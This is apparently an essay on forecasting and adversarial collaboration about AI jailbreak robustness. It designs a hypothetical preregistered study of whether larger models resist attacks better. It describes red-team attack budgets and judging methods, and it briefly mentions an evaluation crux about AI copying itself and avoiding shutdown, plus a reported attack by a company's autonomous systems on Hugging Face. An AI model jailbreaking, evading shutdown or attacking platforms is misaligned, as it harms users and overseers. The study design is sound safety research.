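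Some other questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies released AI systems. So a topic can be widely discussed without being a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same in a separate project, *Conditional Trees*. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of the risk, and wrote 75 questions from their answers. Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of these questions alongside the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

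The interviews took a lot of work, and eight judges is a small sample. The judges also only predicted how much they would update, which nobody can check until the events happen. Even so, asking optimists and sceptics what would change their minds about robustness seems a better start than choosing whichever benchmark is popular.

### A worked example with the size claim

Suppose an optimist thinks the size claim has an 80% chance of being true, and a sceptic thinks it has a 30% chance. They plan a test and agree that a favourable result, in which larger models prove harder to attack, is 70% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. After a favourable result, each multiplies their odds by the Bayes factor, as in the eye movement study. Here that factor is 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3.

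The optimist's odds rise from 4 (80 to 20) to 9.3, a probability of 90%. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.43 to 1, a probability of 50%. An unfavourable result instead multiplies both people's odds by 30 ÷ 70.

The table also shows a stronger test, which both sides agree is 90% likely to give a favourable result if the claim is true and 10% likely to do so if it is false.

| Test | Result | Optimist, starting at 80% | Sceptic, starting at 30% |
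|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (70% and 30%) | Favourable | 90% | 50% |
| Weaker (70% and 30%) | Unfavourable | 63% | 16% |
| Stronger (90% and 10%) | Favourable | 97% | 79% |
| Stronger (90% and 10%) | Unfavourable | 31% | 5% |

After the stronger test, the optimist and the sceptic both think the size claim is probably true if the result is favourable and probably false if it is unfavourable. After the weaker test, the optimist still believes the claim whatever the result, and the sceptic never gives it more than a 50% chance of being true.

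By the institute's measure, the two should expect the weaker test to reduce their disagreement by about 12% and the stronger one by about 57%. The figure for the best crux in the AI risk study was about 5%. The comparison favors the invented example, because its likelihoods are assumptions that real opponents might not accept. But a test of the size claim provides direct evidence about that claim, whereas events before 2030 provide little evidence about 2100.

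Several weaker tests can together provide as much evidence as one strong test. If each test had a 70% chance of a favourable result if the optimist is right and a 30% chance if the sceptic is right, three favourable results would take the optimist to 98% and the sceptic to 84%, provided that the tests were independent. Three tests on the same family of models would not be independent, because a peculiarity of that family could affect all of them.

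### When the two sides disagree about what a result means

All this depends on both sides agreeing about the likelihoods. Suppose the test compares the largest and smallest models that a company sells. The optimist still says that a favourable result is 70% likely if the size claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. The sceptic agrees on the 70% but puts the second figure at 60%, because she suspects that companies give their largest models more safety training.

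A favourable result now raises the optimist's probability to 90% but the sceptic's only to 33%, so the gap grows from 50 percentage points to 57. An unfavourable result lowers their probabilities to 63% and 24%, which narrows the gap to 39 points. Both think the favourable result is more likely than not, and by the institute's measure they should expect the test to increase their disagreement by about 15%.

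Neither person is being unreasonable. Writing down the likelihoods shows that they disagree about whether companies give larger models more safety training. They could investigate that first, or replace the test with one on models that researchers have trained the same way. The sceptic would then have less reason to expect a favourable result if the claim about size were false.

People can even disagree about whether a result supports or weakens a claim. In the AI risk study, most participants would have been more worried if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But some of the concerned group would have been less worried, because it would mean that evaluators were doing their job well and had caught the danger early.

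In *Accelerating scientific progress through Bayesian adversarial collaboration*, Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) proposed building whole collaborations around this kind of updating. They argue that researchers have overemphasized decisive experiments that refute a theory. They would turn each theory into a statistical model that assigns probabilities to possible results, so that theories gain or lose support as evidence accumulates over several studies. An experiment can then be worth running even if it cannot settle the dispute alone.

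Intrepid, the newer collaboration on theories of consciousness, works in this way. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one of its experiments, describes a difficulty in comparing theories that address different things. An experiment may test one theory directly, while supporters of the others need extra assumptions to make any predictions and so have little confidence in those predictions. Looking for a test that every theory makes a prediction about can also lead to a compromise that is peripheral to all of them.

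Likelihoods help with the first problem, because an uncertain prediction counts for less. If one side thinks a result is 55% likely and the other 45%, seeing it changes the odds between their theories by a factor of only about 1.2. Likelihoods don't help with the second problem, because an optimist and a sceptic could agree exactly on the likelihoods for a test of spam filters and still learn little about the jailbreaks that worry them both.

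### How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasts are more useful for settling disputes if people can make them well. Most of the questions in the AI risk study remain open until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group was better at predicting the near future. One condition has already come true, which was that AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture by 2030. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 10%, and the sceptical group gave it 20%. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids.

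The sceptical group did slightly better, but both groups thought the event unlikely. Both had also said that it would barely affect their views, which shows that an event can surprise both sides without being a crux. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the event happened and about 24% if it did not, while the median sceptical participant would put it at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not.

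Forecasters in the earlier tournament, from which the institute recruited the sceptical group, also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected one in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Robustness had a different record in the one prominent set of forecasts that covered it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. One benchmark measured robust accuracy on small photographs, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker slightly alters them. Steinhardt compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *AI Forecasting* (2022).

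| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy on images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four to fall short of the forecast, while mathematics exceeded it fourfold. A sceptic can fairly cite this as a case in which capability rose quickly and robustness did not follow. It is weak evidence about today's dispute, because it covers one year and the robustness benchmark tested image classifiers, not the language models that were improving at mathematics. The forecasts also weren't conditional. Nobody had said in 2021 how much robustness should improve if mathematical ability jumped, a prediction on which an optimist and a sceptic would have disagreed.

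More recent forecasts of capability have continued to be too low. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

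These errors affect conditional forecasts about robustness too. People who expect slow progress may give little thought to a question about what happens if a model reaches some level of capability by 2028, because it seems hypothetical to them. Leaving the date out of the condition would be safer.

### What conditional forecasts cannot do

A conditional forecast can only be scored if its condition comes true. The optimist and the sceptic in the earlier invented example disagreed about a future model without new safeguards. If the developer releases only a protected version, nobody learns who was right. Forecasters also have little incentive to answer carefully about a condition they consider very unlikely. An experiment can solve this problem by testing the model with and without the safeguards, if the researchers have access to both versions.

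Conditional forecasts also don't show whether forecasters think an event would cause the change in risk. Strict AI regulation might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but its adoption might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. Someone who forecasts a higher risk if governments regulate doesn't necessarily think regulation is harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants took account of everything an event would reveal about the world, so they draw few conclusions about whether the events themselves would be good or bad.

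The same confusion could reverse a conclusion about safeguards. Take 100 invented models, of which 50 attract skilled attackers and 50 do not. Developers add a safeguard to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. It lowers the chance of a successful jailbreak from 90% to 70% for the models that attract skilled attackers, and from 40% to 20% for the others. The overall rates are:

with the safeguard: (40 × 70% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 50 = 60%

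without it: (10 × 90% + 40 × 40%) ÷ 50 = 50%

An accurate forecaster would give a model with the safeguard a higher chance of being jailbroken, even though the safeguard makes every model harder to attack. To forecast the safeguard's effect, the two sides should predict the results of testing the same model with and without it.

People may also misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants in the AI risk study often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers had started paying attention. Answers also changed with the time available. One question described two AI disasters, the second much deadlier or costlier. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. On the in-depth version, which took about an hour, the median was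 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute has put the anonymised forecasts online in *adversarial-collab*, so others can check whether the strongest cruxes depend on a few people.

Finally, a forecast is unclear if the rule for deciding what happened is unclear. The strongest crux in the AI risk study required evaluators to conclude that AI could avoid being deactivated "in the wild". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one of the crux's requirements could be read in two ways, one of them much harder to meet than the other requirements. One sceptical participant thought models might meet all three requirements "only barely", which would not be very alarming. If that happened, the two groups could argue about whether the condition had been met, and those who thought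 it had could still disagree about how much it mattered.

Robustness questions are prone to the same problem. "Will the next model be robust to jailbreaks?" doesn't specify which requests will be tested, the attackers' budget, the required success rate or who judges the answers. Before forecasting, the two sides can test a proposed rule for resolving the question by separately applying it to a few past results. If their verdicts differ, they need to rewrite the rule.

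## What would a joint, preregistered test of robustness and scale look like?

The study described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named. It would use open-weight models that researchers can train themselves to test whether larger models are harder to attack and whether they gain more from adversarial training.

Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) has come closest to such a study. It sets out a plan for measuring how the effort of making a model safe changes with its size, and Canale registered a first application before examining the outcomes. That application reanalysed data that Howe and colleagues had released on Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The computing power a defender needed to bring attack success on the spam task down to 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten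 times as large took about four times as much to protect. As a share of the computing power used in the model's original training, the amount fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

This supports the training claim, but Canale measured the defender's resource use, not the attacker's, and did not collaborate with researchers who held the opposing view. The smaller models also went through more rounds of adversarial training than the larger ones, which probably inflated their resource use. A joint study could avoid all three limitations.

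### The parties and the claims

Three groups of two researchers take part. The optimists expect larger models to be harder to attack even without adversarial training. The sceptics expect size to make little difference with or without it. The third group expects size to help only with adversarial training. Each group includes at least one person who firmly believes its position.

The arbiter is a statistician who has taken no position on the dispute and receives no money from AI companies. The arbiter keeps the sealed material, runs the analysis and settles any disagreement that the groups cannot resolve within two weeks.

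The groups spend their first six weeks on definitions. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes the experience of 15 teams of opponents, mostly in neuroscience. Opponents often meant different things by the same key term, and some disputes largely disappeared once they noticed this. The teams also got much more from a series of online discussions, with time to think in between, than from one long meeting.

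The study tests the size claim and the training claim. It leaves out the capability claim, which would need far more independent models, and the race claim, which would need data on attackers' resources.

### The models and their training

Canale's plan requires at least five sizes per model family, with the largest about 100 times the size of the smallest. It also requires base models, which haven't yet had their developer's instruction and safety training. The researchers give every base model the same instruction and safety training, then copy each one and put one copy through adversarial training with 5,000 attacked examples. Six families with five sizes each, in two versions per size, make 60 models.

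The copies without adversarial training test the claim about size. They still need some safety training, because a model that complies with every harmful request has no refusals for an attack to overcome. Larger models may learn more from this training, so a sceptic could attribute any apparent effect of size to the training instead. The groups therefore agree in advance that "trained alike" includes this basic safety training.

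The researchers train models of every size on the same number of attacked examples, which tests the version of the training claim most favourable to large models. In two of the model families, they repeat the adversarial training with equal computing power for every size and report those results separately.

Training the largest models in full would be expensive. In a second study, on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Canale left each model unchanged and trained only a small add-on. For the largest model, the add-on held 0.3% of the parameters. The illustration uses the same shortcut, although full training might give different results.

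Six suitable families from six developers are hard to find. Qwen2.5 qualifies easily, with seven sizes. The newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families have base models with about 2 billion parameters, which *Puro-2B* (2026) used for comparison. Their larger models include ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, which appear in *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for AI agents, but these are only about 15 times as large. Qwen3.5 also has a model with 397 billion parameters, but it uses only 17 billion of them at a time, so its effective size is debatable. Researchers could train additional small models themselves, since *Puro-2B* describes one that cost no more than $5,090, but additional large models would cost far more.

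### Attack teams with fixed budgets

The optimists and the sceptics each nominate two attack teams, and the third group chooses 300 harmful requests. The arbiter checks that answering each request would break a published policy. This check is necessary because when Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from an earlier study, they found that answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's policy.

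The teams develop their attacks on 100 of the requests, using a seventh family that is not part of the test. The arbiter then randomly splits each team's attack types in half. One half supplies the examples for adversarial training, and the other stays sealed until the final test. Because the split is random, neither team can hold back the attacks that suit its case.

In the final test, each team attacks every model with its sealed types of attack, on the 200 requests it has not seen. It has eight working hours per model and 10,000 calls per request, where a call means that the attacked model processes one input. The hours add up to about one person's working year:

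4 teams × 60 models × 8 hours = 1,920 hours

Human attackers take part throughout because they find weaknesses that fixed attacks miss. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Teams may therefore adapt their attacks to each model. They may also reuse an attack that worked on another model, so they attack the models in random order to avoid systematically favoring any size. The arbiter hides the models' names, but a team can often guess a model's size from its answers.

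### Measuring attack cost

The primary outcome is the smallest number of calls per request that any one team needs to break half of the 200 requests. Using the best team's result reflects what a real attacker would do and stops a weak team from making a model look robust. The study counts calls instead of computing power because larger models take more computing power to run even if they are no harder to fool.

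For each family, the arbiter fits a straight line to the logarithms of model size and the number of calls needed to break each model. The groups disagree about the slope of that line. At a slope of 0.4, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 2.5 times as many calls to break.

To exclude models that resist attacks by refusing almost everything, the researchers also send each model 500 harmless requests, including some that sound alarming. A model must refuse no more than 5% of these requests and score within two points of its original result on a general benchmark. If it fails, the researchers adjust its safety training once and test it again. If it fails again, they leave it out and report the exclusion.

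#### Judging errors

An AI judge screens the responses first, but its verdicts cannot be final. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters checked 6,642 attack responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. The paper also found that false alarms most inflate the apparent success rates of attacks that make a great many attempts.

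A team may therefore submit at most five attacks per request for judging. The arbiter runs each attack five times and counts the request as broken only if the judge flags at least three of the five responses. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of responses to failed attacks, independently each time, a failed attack is counted as a success about 0.9% of the time. If a team submits five failed attacks, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is counted as a success.

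In practice a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Human raters who do not know which model wrote what therefore label 100 responses from each model, half of them flagged and half not. From these 6,000 labels, the arbiter estimates the judge's errors separately for each model size and corrects the success rates:

true success rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

Here h is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose the judge catches 90% of successes at every size but wrongly flags 10% of small models' failures and 30% of large models'. If the measured success rate is 50% at both sizes, the true rate is 50% for the small models and 33% for the large ones. Without the correction, the study would underestimate the robustness of large models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that removes false alarms but cannot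 restore successes the judge missed, so the raters here also check responses the judge did not flag.

#### Attackers who stop early

Attackers tend to switch targets when one seems hopeless. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could switch models freely and made about 12,000 attempts against the most robust model, compared with 19,600 against the least robust.

This could change the study's result. Suppose breaking half the requests takes 500 calls per request on a model with 1 billion parameters and 20,000 on one with 100 billion. The true slope is then 0.80. If the arbiter recorded the budget of 10,000 calls as the number needed to break the larger model, the slope would be 0.65. If the teams gave up after 3,000 calls and the arbiter recorded that number, the slope would be 0.39.

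When a team stops before its attack succeeds, the arbiter records that success takes more calls than the team tried, and uses a statistical method designed for such incomplete measurements. The method works well only if the decision to stop is unrelated to how hard the model is to attack. Teams are therefore paid for all their hours, and a program continues with their best attack until it has used all the allotted calls.

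If too many models survive the whole budget, no method can recover the slope. Canale met this problem with models trained only against a weak attack. None of them reached the safety target within the range the researchers measured, so the researchers could not make an estimate. As a fallback, if more than a third of a family's models survive, the arbiter measures every model in that family by the attack effort needed to break 20% of the requests.

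### How many models are enough?

The obvious alternative is to compare finished models from many developers, but this takes a very large sample. Two contests found a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that strength at the 5% significance level, a study needs:

number of models = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z]² + 3 ≈ 79

Here z is 0.32, the correlation converted to the same scale as before. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

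The formula assumes independent models, but models from one developer are not independent. Suppose a study includes six models per developer, and any two from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5 in both capability and robustness. The required number of models then rises by a factor of roughly 1 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, to about 178 models from 30 developers. Models are much easier to collect than developers. For example, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models from only five families.

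Comparing sizes within a family removes many of the differences between developers. The precision then depends mainly on how much the slope varies from one family to another. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their mean across six families is:

0.3 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.12

The 0.3 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In Canale's reanalysis, the logarithms of the costs scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.59. With five evenly spaced sizes over a hundredfold range, that much scatter gives each family's slope a standard error of about 0.16. If the true slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total is:

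√(0.25² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.30

With only six families, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors, or about 0.31, to each side. The study would detect a true mean slope of 0.4 about three times in four, but a slope of 0.2 only about one time in four.

More attack attempts would not narrow the interval much, because differences between families would leave a standard error of 0.10 even with perfect measurements. Including more families would narrow it, but if the researchers found only four developers with suitable families, the interval would widen to 0.48 on each side.

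### Predictions and thresholds

To test the training claim, the arbiter subtracts each family's slope without adversarial training from its slope with it. If this extra slope is zero, adversarial training multiplies the attack cost by the same factor at every size. If it is positive, the factor is greater for larger models. The groups register these predictions:

| Group | Slope without adversarial training | Extra slope from adversarial training |
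|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Third group | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sceptics | 0 | 0.1 |

All three agree that 0.4 is the smallest slope that should affect decisions about safeguards. They apply the same rules to the slope and the extra slope:

- The result supports the claim if the estimate is at least 0.4 and the whole 95% interval is above 0.
- The result counts against the claim if the whole interval is below 0.4.
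- Any other result is inconclusive.

At the expected precision, an estimated slope of 0.4 or more supports a claim, one below about 0.09 counts against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. The table shows roughly how often each verdict would occur for different true slopes.

| True mean slope | Supports the claim | Inconclusive | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 1% | 25% | 75% |
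| 0.2 | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | Less than 5% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 5% | Less than 1% |

The test distinguishes well between the optimists' and sceptics' predictions. If the true value is halfway between 0 and 0.4, however, the result will usually be inconclusive, and the groups must accept that before they start. A verdict against the size claim would mean that the effect of size is probably too small to rely on, not that there is no effect.

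The groups register the plan, including the analysis code, using Vaccaro's template for AI experiments. The working attacks stay private.

### Three conditional forecasts

The groups also forecast events that the study will not settle. The conditions have no dates, so that people who expect slow progress still take them seriously.

1. If the study supports the size claim, will the next suitable family have a slope of at least 0.4? The groups also answer for the case in which the study does not support the claim. The question is about the first family released after registration that meets the study's requirements and comes from a new developer. The arbiter repeats the test on it with the same training, requests and budgets. The answer is yes if the estimated slope is at least 0.4, whatever its interval.
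2. If the study supports the training claim, will the result extend to a model with more than 300 billion parameters? The arbiter applies the same adversarial training to the largest open-weight model with a base version. The answer is yes if its attack cost is at least half of what the average trend in the study predicts.
3. If somebody publishes a new attack that cuts the cost of breaking the smallest models at least tenfold, will it do the same to the largest? The arbiter tests the first such attack on the smallest and largest models in all six families, after adversarial training, and compares the median costs before and after its publication.

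| Question | Optimists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| 1, if the study supports the size claim | 75% | 60% |
| 1, if it does not | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% |

Even a convinced optimist should not give a probability much above 75% on the first question. If slopes average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of families will have a slope below 0.4.

The answers to the first question also show how much the study could achieve. Suppose the optimists see a 70% chance that it will support the size claim, and the sceptics a 10% chance. Their overall forecasts for the next family are then:

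optimists: 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 40% = 64.5%

sceptics: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

The gap would shrink from about 50 percentage points to 15 if the study supported the size claim and to 30 if it did not, so the size claim is a good crux. The two sides disagree most on the third question, because the optimists think large models have learned something general about attacks, while the sceptics think they have learned to resist familiar ones.

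### Three invented outcomes

| Outcome | Slope without adversarial training (95% interval) | Extra slope from adversarial training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Only training helps larger models more | 0.05 (−0.26 to 0.36) | 0.50 (0.19 to 0.81) |
| Only size matters | 0.55 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.05 (−0.26 to 0.36) |
| The families disagree | 0.30 (−0.06 to 0.66) | 0.25 (−0.06 to 0.56) |

If size adds little robustness by itself but makes adversarial training more effective, the result counts against the size claim and supports the training claim. In that case, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 1.1 times as much effort to attack as the smaller one before adversarial training and 3.5 times as much after it. The optimists have agreed to write that size alone did not make models usefully harder to attack, and the sceptics that the same defensive examples achieved more in larger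 models. Both accept that a developer who skips adversarial training shouldn't expect size to make up for it.

If only size matters, the sceptics have to concede the size claim. The optimists and the third group have to concede that adversarial training multiplied the effort an attack takes by about the same factor at every size, much as Howe and colleagues found in classifiers. The sceptics may still argue that attacks take too little effort. If the smallest model takes 50 calls per request to break, a model 100 times as large takes about 630 calls, which a program can make in minutes. The groups agreed beforehand that a slope cannot show whether a defence is strong enough.

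The third outcome is inconclusive on both claims. Suppose the six slopes without adversarial training are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Nobody may describe the average of 0.3 as a trend in their favour. The families seem to form two clusters, so the groups have agreed to look for a difference between the clusters, such as the amount of training text, and to label any finding as exploratory. They then test that finding on families outside the study. Six more families with similar variation would also narrow the interval to about 0.22 on each side.

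### An attack discovered after registration

Attack methods change quickly, so an outsider may publish a better one while the study is under way. Under the registered rules, teams may use any attack published before the final test begins. Later attacks cannot change the main verdict, because otherwise either side could keep searching until it found one that helped its case. To keep the study from becoming outdated, the arbiter also runs any important new attack on all 60 models, with the same number of calls, and reports the result separately.

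It has to run on every size because a stronger attack does not necessarily change the slope. If it makes every model ten times cheaper to break, all the models are less secure but the slope stays the same. Suppose instead that it halves the cost for the smallest models and cuts it tenfold for models 100 times as large. The slope then falls by:

log(10 ÷ 2) ÷ log(100) ≈ 0.35

An estimate of 0.55 would drop to 0.20, and the size claim would go from supported to inconclusive. The groups have agreed that if this happens, they will write in the article's summary that the original verdict holds only for attacks known when the final test began.

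### From small models to the largest

The largest model in Qwen2.5 has 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), has 1.6 trillion, more than 20 times as many. A straight line fitted to results from the smaller models may not predict results at that size.

Canale shows mathematically how this can happen to defenders. If a developer has to fix several kinds of safety problem, and the effort for each grows at its own steady rate, the problem whose effort grows fastest eventually accounts for most of the total. A line fitted to small models then underestimates the effort that large ones need.

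For attack cost, the error is likely to go the other way. Defenders have to add up the costs of all their problems, but an attacker can choose the cheapest attack. Take two invented attacks, with N in billions of parameters:

calls needed for attack A = 100 × N^0.8

calls needed for attack B = 1,000 × N^0.2

Attack A takes fewer calls than attack B for models up to about 46 billion parameters. Researchers who tested only models up to that size would find a slope of 0.8 and predict that breaking a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes about 36,600 calls, but attack B would break it with about 4,400. Ehghaghi and colleagues found this kind of difference between real high-effort and low-effort attacks. Canale also cites a type of attack that needs fewer examples to work against larger models, so the effort it takes could fall as models grow.

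The study can partly check for this. The arbiter reports the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes, since a slope that falls towards the top of the range is a warning. The arbiter also fits each family's line without its largest model and uses the line to predict that model's attack cost. Canale's reanalysis passed a test of this kind, although its largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters. The second forecast question extends the check to a much larger model. The groups have agreed to claim nothing about models larger than those in the study until the arbiter has tested that model.

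## Can such a test keep up with the models and stay independent of their makers?

The study described above would probably take about a year. The groups spend six weeks on definitions, and each attack team gets 480 hours, or 12 weeks full-time, for the final test. The researchers also have to train 60 models, develop attacks and check thousands of responses. By the time they publish, companies may have replaced their leading models several times. Companies also control much of the information needed to test their models, and a bad result could do them a lot of harm.

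### How long joint studies take

| Study | Starting point | Main results | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of consciousness | Planning began in 2018 | 2025 | About seven years |
| Income and happiness | Killingsworth published a conflicting result in 2021 | 2023 | About two years |
| Ego depletion in 23 laboratories, with a plan reviewed in advance | The procedure came from a 2014 study | 2016 | About two years |
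| AI extinction risk | Discussions began in April 2023 | 2024 | About one year |

The quickest of these projects collected forecasts and ran no experiments. A Registered Report at an annual AI conference would take at least a year, because it needs two rounds of review.

Models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in early July 2026, and by 17 November Gray Swan had published tests of GPT-6.2. Gray Swan's tracker added reports on five new models from OpenAI and Google between 10 and 18 November. Progress may also be accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the best estimate of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is that Anthropic's recent progress has been twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. If the pace has doubled, a two-year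 study spans as much progress as four years did before.

### A careful result that dated

METR's own research shows how quickly a good study can go out of date. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

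METR published the result that July, when newer models than most of the programmers had used were already available. It began a second trial in August. In February 2026 it reported that returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial may have understated AI's benefit, and METR decided to change the design.

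The original result was therefore out of date within about a year, and repeating the experiment couldn't properly update it because AI had changed how programmers worked. Robustness researchers could have the same problem if skilled attackers come to depend on AI tools and nobody can measure what they achieve without them.

The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them may last longer, because it is about people rather than a particular model. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it criticised the company's staff survey partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

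### Making the test repeatable

The groups could register their protocol once and rerun it on each suitable new model family without arguing again about definitions and thresholds. A family of five sizes in two versions makes 10 models, which would take each attack team 80 hours, or two weeks full-time. Adding families would also narrow the 95% interval, from about ±0.31 with six to about ±0.19 with twelve, if slopes vary as much as the study assumes. The plan should fix in advance when the arbiter will analyse the combined results, so that neither side can call for a verdict when chance favours it.

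METR has already taken a similar approach to a different question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent four weeks assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model.

Reruns need new attacks, because developers can train their models to resist old ones. But if the attacks change, a new model may look weak only because the attackers have improved. Researchers can separate the two effects by also running the new attacks on an old model. Suppose last year's model took 100 calls per request to break with last year's attacks and takes only 25 with this year's. This year's model takes 200 calls with this year's attacks. Then:

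change in attack cost = effect of the newer model × effect of the newer attacks

200 ÷ 100 = (200 ÷ 25) × (25 ÷ 100) = 8 × 0.25

The newer model is eight times as hard to break, but attackers need only a quarter as many calls as before. Such comparisons would also provide evidence on the race claim. They require old models to remain available, which is usually true of open-weight models but not of withdrawn commercial models.

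Slopes stay useful longer than results for particular models. An attack success rate for GPT-5.6 matters less once GPT-6.2 replaces it. Researchers can use a slope to predict the next family's results and then check the prediction. METR could have estimated a trend in the same way if the programmers in its trial had used several generations of AI models. A slope can still become outdated, for example if developers adopt a new kind of safety training that works especially well on small models.

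Automation could make reruns faster, since AI models can already carry out attacks and screen the responses. These models also improve from year to year, so the arbiter could keep one attacking model unchanged for comparisons over time and add the best current one to show what real attackers can do. People would still need to look for attacks that programs miss, check the AI judge and settle disputes.

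### What outsiders can see

The hypothetical study uses open-weight models because companies rarely disclose the size and training of their closed ones, and nobody can calculate a slope without knowing the models' sizes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company cannot share publicly.

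A company could give this information to the arbiter alone. The slope depends only on the ratio between two sizes, so the arbiter would not need the sizes themselves. But publishing both the slope and the attack costs would reveal the ratio:

N₂ / N₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^(1 ÷ slope)

If the larger model takes four times as many calls to break and the slope is 0.3, readers can work out that it is about 100 times the size of the smaller one. The arbiter would therefore have to publish the slope without the call counts, or an average across several companies.

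The company may also change its safeguards during the test, especially if testers report what they find. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warn developers about universal jailbreaks before publishing them. Fixing such a flaw protects users, but a team halfway through a 12-week test would then face a different system. If the company gave the testers a frozen copy of the model and its safeguards, it could fix the public version immediately while the test continued on the copy. Without a frozen copy, the arbiter could run the same few standard attacks at the start and end of the test to detect changes.

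Evaluators also need enough time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with the earlier o1. A short test tends to make a model look robust because attackers have to stop before they find an attack that works. If companies allowed less time for each new model, robustness would seem to improve even if it had not.

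### The terms companies offered in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links OpenAI's promise to an attack by the company's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

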